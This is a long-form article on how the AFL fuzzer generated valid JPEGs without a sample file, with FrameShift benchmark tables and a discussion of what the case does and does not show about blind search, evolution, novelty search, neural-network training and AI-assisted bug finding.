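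Green and colleagues added FrameShift to AFL++ and to another fuzzer, LibAFL, and tested both on 16 targets. They ran each fuzzer ten times for 48 hours without a sample file, and ten times with one. Coverage rose by 6% on average. For AFL++, FrameShift produced a statistically significant gain in 15 of the 32 combinations of target and starting point, and a significant loss in 6. The largest gain was 83%, in runs on a JPEG library without a sample file. The worst losses were about 12–13%, on the font library FreeType and on libxml2. The queues for those two targets grew to tens of thousands of files, and FrameShift spent too much time analysing them.

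AFL++ turned FrameShift on by default in version 4.40 and limits its analysis to 10% of the fuzzing time. According to Green, the result with this limit is neutral or positive on every target. FrameShift still finds nothing in some audio and video formats that include markers for recovering from lost data. Decoders for these formats can use the markers to resume after a wrong length, so the first part of the experiment does no visible damage.

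### What a sample file is worth

The FrameShift tests also nearly repeat the JPEG run. One target was libjpeg-turbo, a faster relative of the library djpeg uses, and half the runs began without a sample image. Each run lasted 48 hours on one core, about the same computing time as Zalewski's six hours on eight cores, though on newer hardware. The table gives the average number of edges reached.

| Target | Starting point | AFL | AFL++ | AFL++ with FrameShift |
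|---|---|---|---|---|
| libjpeg-turbo | No sample | 656 | 950 | 1,739 |
| libjpeg-turbo | One sample | 2,299 | 2,367 | 2,344 |
| libpcap | No sample | 36 | 2,835 | 3,041 |
| libpcap | One sample | 2,497 | 2,678 | 3,010 |
| TPM simulator | No sample | 2,409 | 2,209 | 2,845 |
| TPM simulator | One sample | 2,868 | 2,696 | 3,180 |

Without a sample, AFL reached less than a third as many edges in the JPEG library as it did with one. This suggests that a search without a sample typically leaves much of a JPEG decoder unexplored after that much computing. Edge counts don't show whether any run produced a decodable image, so they neither confirm nor contradict Zalewski's result.

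Knowledge of the format made up for a missing sample to different degrees. FrameShift closed a little over half the gap for AFL++ on JPEG, and made no significant difference once the fuzzer had a real image. On libpcap, AFL++ did slightly better without a sample than with one, whereas AFL depended on the sample almost completely. On libpng, AFL reached 1,549 edges without a sample and 1,936 with one. The libpng result doesn't test Zalewski's prediction that PNG would be difficult for the 2014 tool, because it came from a 2020 version of AFL that could use dictionaries.

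FrameShift helped on the simulator for TPMs, which are security chips, even when the fuzzers started from a valid message. In a separate test on this target, Green and colleagues used a single starting message with three nested length fields. In ten runs of 48 hours each, AFL, AFL++ and three other fuzzers never produced a message of a new size that passed all three length checks. AFL++ with FrameShift produced 14, and LibAFL with FrameShift produced 8. The starting message gave the fuzzers one valid set of lengths, but they also needed information about which bytes had to change together.

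## How the case is used in arguments about search and AI

Most people who cite the JPEG run are writing about software testing. The security specialist David A. Wheeler (2015) contrasted AFL with "simple dumb random fuzzers", which he thought could test programs only shallowly. He used the run as evidence that AFL gets unusually deep into a program, even from a "hideously bad starting point". The whitepaper hosted by AFL++ cites the run as a practical result of letting the queue grow instead of replacing old files with better ones.

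Gutmann cited the run alongside a surprising result of his own. He had given AFL a key file in the PKCS #15 format and later found his program running its code for PGP keyrings. AFL had turned the file into a keyring, which has a completely different format. The keyring had valid syntax but no meaningful content, much like Zalewski's JPEGs. This makes it less likely that the JPEG result was a fluke of one decoder, although Gutmann's seed, a binary file of about 1,200 bytes, gave AFL more raw material than "hello".

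Lecture slides by Erik Poll of Radboud University present the run as AFL "learning the JPG file format". That overstates the result, because AFL ended up with a collection of files and a record of edges. Neither describes the format, and AFL couldn't have used them to encode a given photograph.

Writing about search or AI rarely cites the case. Gwern Branwen, who writes essays on statistics and AI, keeps a copy of *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* on his website and lists it in his *‘RL exploration’ directory*. The directory is a reading list on exploration in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. It gives only the post's title, in the same list as the papers on novelty search. Branwen evidently sees the run as an example of exploration, but he doesn't argue anything from it there.

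In 2014, a few weeks after the JPEG run, commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News discussed Zalewski's XML result in the thread *Nobody expects CDATA sections in XML*. Much of the thread is an argument about whether XML is a good format. One commenter also recommended the JPEG story, and another asked how long AFL would take to reach consciousness and got the reply "About 13 years, if all goes as planned." The run does not seem to have become a standard example on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss optimisation and AI.

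### The argument in four steps

Several writers don't mention the AFL run but make the argument it seems to illustrate. In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, Branwen writes that animals, automatic solvers and evolutionary AI start out dumb but can be very good at surprising people in the long run. They have no theory of the system they are exploring, so they can't trust a wrong one too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argues in *The Wonder of Evolution* that the marvel of evolution is that it works at all while being "stupid and inefficient". Elmore applies the idea to AI in *AI is found, not designed*. Developers search for a set of parameters that performs well, a process she considers basically the same as natural selection.

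Applied to the JPEG run, the argument goes like this:

1. AFL had no model of what a JPEG is.
2. It still produced a complex file that a real decoder accepted.
3. An optimiser's lack of understanding therefore sets no limit on what it can find.
4. The same is true of other simple optimisers, including those that train AI systems.

The first step holds. AFL's list of interesting integers reflects some experience of how programs fail, but nothing in the tool concerns images.

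The second step is also true, but AFL was not searching for valid files. David MacIver (2016) built a related fuzzer on AFL's instrumentation and reported that almost none of the files it produced were valid. This didn't surprise him, because he expected his tool to keep only enough of a file to reach a particular branch. Such a file is valid only if the target reaches that branch after it has finished checking the file. AFL produced an image because djpeg has code that runs only when there is an image to decode.

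The third step goes too far, because understanding can make an enormous difference. AFL has essentially no chance of guessing Zalewski's 14-character string, but a programmer could read it in the source code and type it in. The run supports the weaker claim that an optimiser can do without understanding when it can detect partial progress and build on it. How far this applies to other searches depends on how often they allow partial progress to be detected and built on.

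### How much the decoder gave away

The strongest objection is that AFL recovered the structure of a JPEG from a program that already contained it. Zalewski came close to making this objection himself in *afl-fuzz*, where he wrote that he had been "genuinely surprised" by the JPEG, but that the fuzzer had only worked its way through a long series of conditions on individual bytes. People wrote those conditions from the JPEG specification.

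A fixed target also limits how much AFL can find, so it eventually runs out of new behaviour. With eight count ranges for each of the 65,536 positions in the later version's map, a run can add at most 524,288 files to the queue, however long it lasts. By contrast, Joel Lehman, who developed novelty search with Kenneth Stanley, says in *Joel Lehman, OpenAI*, an interview with the AI company Imbue, that he would like to see a search that could run for a billion years and keep surprising people, as evolution has.

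A commenter on the Hacker News thread compared AFL to the "weasel" program, which Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program starts from 28 random characters, makes many copies with random changes, and keeps whichever copy best matches the phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. Guessing each character separately takes at most 27 × 28 = 756 tries. Dawkins used the program to show how much it helps to build on partial successes. He also warned that the program was misleading as a model of evolution, which has no distant target.

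Both searches succeed because the attempts needed for each step add up instead of multiplying. But the weasel program contains its whole answer from the start, while djpeg contains only tests that an enormous number of different files would pass. Nobody chose the blank grey picture that AFL found first. AFL's other finds are closer to the weasel, because libxml2 already contained the CDATA opening and the compressor in *AFL experiments* already contained the words.

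A search can also use a score that doesn't describe a particular answer. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* presents a minimal model in which a rule determines how a pattern grows from a single cell on a grid of coloured cells. The search starts from a rule under which every pattern dies at once. It changes one outcome of the rule at random and keeps the change if the pattern lives longer but still eventually dies. One rule in the essay produces an intricate structure that dies out after exactly 51 steps. The score measures only how long the structure lasts and contains no information about its shape.

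Opponents of evolution have made a similar objection to evolutionary programs in general, arguing that the programmer must have smuggled in the answer. Thomas (2010), in *War of the Weasels*, describes a public mathematics contest in which such a program beat a representative of the intelligent design movement. A program can measure how good a solution to a mathematical problem is without already containing the best one.

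The usual reply to the objection is that natural environments also give graded feedback. An animal with slightly better eyesight may leave more offspring, even though its eye is far from perfect. Green compares this directly to fuzzing, treating a cell as a machine that takes DNA as input and has the functions of proteins as its output. On this view, every successful search depends on structure in whatever it searches, so AFL's reliance on djpeg is not unusual.

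That feedback can exist without anyone intending it. In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, Branwen mentions a weakness that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found in locks with a master key. Each pin in such a lock accepts two heights, one for the ordinary key and one for the master, and the lock opens even if a key mixes the two. Someone with an ordinary key can therefore change one cut at a time and see whether the lock still opens. For a lock with five pins and ten possible heights each, finding the master key this way takes at most 45 tests, compared with up to 100,000 for trying every combination. Neither the lock's designers nor the programmers of djpeg meant to reveal partial matches.

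The reply shows that the decoder's help doesn't disqualify the example, but it doesn't show that other problems offer the same help. One commenter on the thread predicted that AFL would fail against a comparison of cryptographic hashes, because changing the input scrambles the whole hash and a near miss looks no different from any other failure. Another pointed out that AFL came with an example of how to patch a PNG library, because the checksums would otherwise block most progress. Someone who knew only that PNG and JPEG both store pictures would have had no reason to expect AFL to do better with one than the other.

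### What carries over to training a neural network

The fourth step runs from AFL to the training of AI systems. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A training program measures the network's error on some examples and works out how the error would change if each parameter, or weight, changed slightly. It then adjusts all the weights together:

```
new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error
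```

Gradient descent has an advantage over AFL because the gradient gives a direction for every weight at once, whereas AFL has to try a change to see whether it does anything new. Developers also choose an error measure that changes smoothly with the weights. Unlike AFL, however, gradient descent normally adjusts a single network and keeps no queue of earlier versions to return to.

The products of the two searches differ even more. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes two algorithms in a system that learns to play Pac-Man. The outer one is the learning algorithm, which edits the model, and the inner one is the model itself, which chooses moves based on the screen. Evolution and the brain form a similar pair. AFL has an outer algorithm, but it produces a file rather than an inner algorithm. The file only has to affect one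 program in a new way, whereas a trained model is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also works on inputs outside its training data.

The run is therefore poor evidence about what a trained model will be like. It can't show whether a simple training process will produce a model that understands its subject or one that has only memorised examples. Evolution is a much better precedent, because its products include brains. Lehman calls it amazing that a "volitionless process produced volition", and nothing comparable appeared among the files AFL generated for djpeg.

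Even the comparison with evolution is disputed. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that alignment methods based on gradient descent will fail. They point out that natural selection optimised humans purely for reproduction, yet people use contraception. The essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* replies that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding, with a breeder who chooses what to reward. AFL resembles neither process very closely. JPEGs do not reproduce on their own, and nobody rewarded AFL for making images, although someone who saw only its output might conclude that it had been trying to make them.

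### Searches that needed a different idea of novelty

The JPEG run most closely resembles programs that keep a record of where they have been. Lehman and Stanley developed novelty search using a maze and a simulated robot controlled by a very small neural network. In the interview, Lehman explains that the maze had a promising-looking dead end, where a search that rewarded getting closer to the exit nearly always got stuck. Novelty search ignored the exit and rewarded the robot for ending up somewhere different from earlier attempts, and it solved the maze consistently.

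Lehman says that the argument depends mostly on the analogy between this maze and problems people care about. He believes that many ambitious problems have the same misleading dead ends. The maze can't show whether he is right, because its designers put the dead end there on purpose. It is also small enough that a search for new places will eventually reach the exit. In a larger space, a search could keep finding new but useless places almost indefinitely.

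Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies a loop similar to AFL's to video games with very rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. It keeps an archive of saved game states, where AFL keeps files. It returns to one of these states, tries random actions from there, and updates the archive if it reaches a new situation or finds a better route to an old one. In its original form, the search produced only sequences of moves that worked when the game ran exactly the same way each time. To get a general skill that also worked when conditions varied, Ecoffet and colleagues had to train a neural network on those sequences, a learning step that AFL doesn't have.

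AFL struggles with many games because branches in the code are a poor guide to progress. As a character walks through a level, the game can take the same branches at every step. The fuzzing extension *IJON SPACE EXPLORER* lets a person add a hint to the target's source code, usually a single line, to specify what else AFL should treat as new. With such hints, AFL can complete *Super Mario Bros.* IJON also includes a function for measuring the distance between two strings, which can reveal the partial matches that an atomic comparison hides. Someone has to understand the program before adding these hints. *SandPuppy*, by Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, describes a technique for finding suitable variables automatically.

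The software-testing company Antithesis also completed *Super Mario Bros.* with its own tool, in about 45 minutes on a 2018 workstation processor. The only hints it gave the tool were the memory locations of Mario's horizontal and vertical position and the current level. In August 2025, Antithesis wrote about the 1986 game *Metroid*, where the same approach got stuck at a red door that takes five missiles to open. A search that looks only for new positions doesn't favor saving missiles, because it treats standing at the door with five missiles the same as standing there with none.

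In *optimizing our way through metroid*, Antithesis calls *Metroid* the hardest Nintendo game it had beaten so far. It succeeded mainly by giving the fuzzer a separate quantity to optimise while it explored. Novelty alone had been enough for Mario, once people had chosen the right variables, but *Metroid* also needed something like a conventional goal. Zalewski didn't have to choose variables or a goal for the JPEG run. The branches in djpeg corresponded closely to the parts of a JPEG, so AFL's general definition of novelty happened to suit the format.

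### Whether AI bug-finding is brute force

Since 2025, security researchers have compared fuzzers with large language models, which can look for bugs by reading code. Dave Aitel, who wrote some of the early fuzzers, made this comparison on the mailing list Dailydave in January 2025. He recalled that 25 years earlier people had thought fuzzing stupid, because clever researchers found flaws by analysing code. Fuzzing had since become a normal part of software development at large companies. Aitel concluded that fuzzing is a form of reasoning, and that language models reason too, though "in a very different way". He expected organisations that didn't use language models widely for security to fall behind within a couple of years.

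Aitel's use of "reasoning" is very broad. AFL tests a change, records the result and uses it to decide what to try next. If that counts as reasoning, then the weasel program also reasons. Aitel also listed limits of fuzzing that point to a real difference. A fuzzer can show that a flaw exists but not what it is, and semi-random exploration is often too crude to reach the important bugs, even when coverage guides it.

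Bailey (2025), in *Re: (the root of the root and the bud of the bud)*, answered with a story about a fuzzer he wrote in the late 1990s. It worked, though badly, and a friend convinced him that he didn't understand the flaws it was finding well enough to improve it. He stopped developing it and studied the underlying science instead. Bailey worried that engineers were now repeating his mistake with language models whose inner workings they couldn't explain. He didn't dispute that the models were useful, but he worried that people might come to depend on results they no longer understood.

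On the other side of the debate, tef (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon on 8 April 2026 that a fuzzer will always find a bug if it has enough computing time, so its results usually demonstrate "resources not algorithms". tef argued that hacking suits this approach because an attack needs to work only a tiny fraction of the time. One reply called the post "cope" and said that the resources needed to find and exploit bugs had apparently fallen dramatically, even for bugs that had survived many earlier investigations. Another objected that AFL had already reduced those resources massively by using coverage. A third said that any linter, a simple tool for spotting suspicious code, would have caught the newly reported bugs if anyone had run it on old programs.

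Zalewski's test on GNU patch counts against tef's general claim, because AFL got much further than blind fuzzing with about the same number of runs. "Enough computing time" can also mean longer than the age of the universe, as it does for the 14-character string. A language model that reads the source code can copy that string into a test file, so "brute force" is a poor description of how it gets past the check.

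The replies to tef disagree about how hard the newly discovered bugs were to find, and none includes figures. The bugs mainly show that nobody had looked if a linter would have caught them, but if they had survived years of well-funded fuzzing, the models must have contributed something that more computing time had not. A fair comparison would run a fuzzer, a linter and a language model on the same code with the same budget, and count the bugs that only one of them found.
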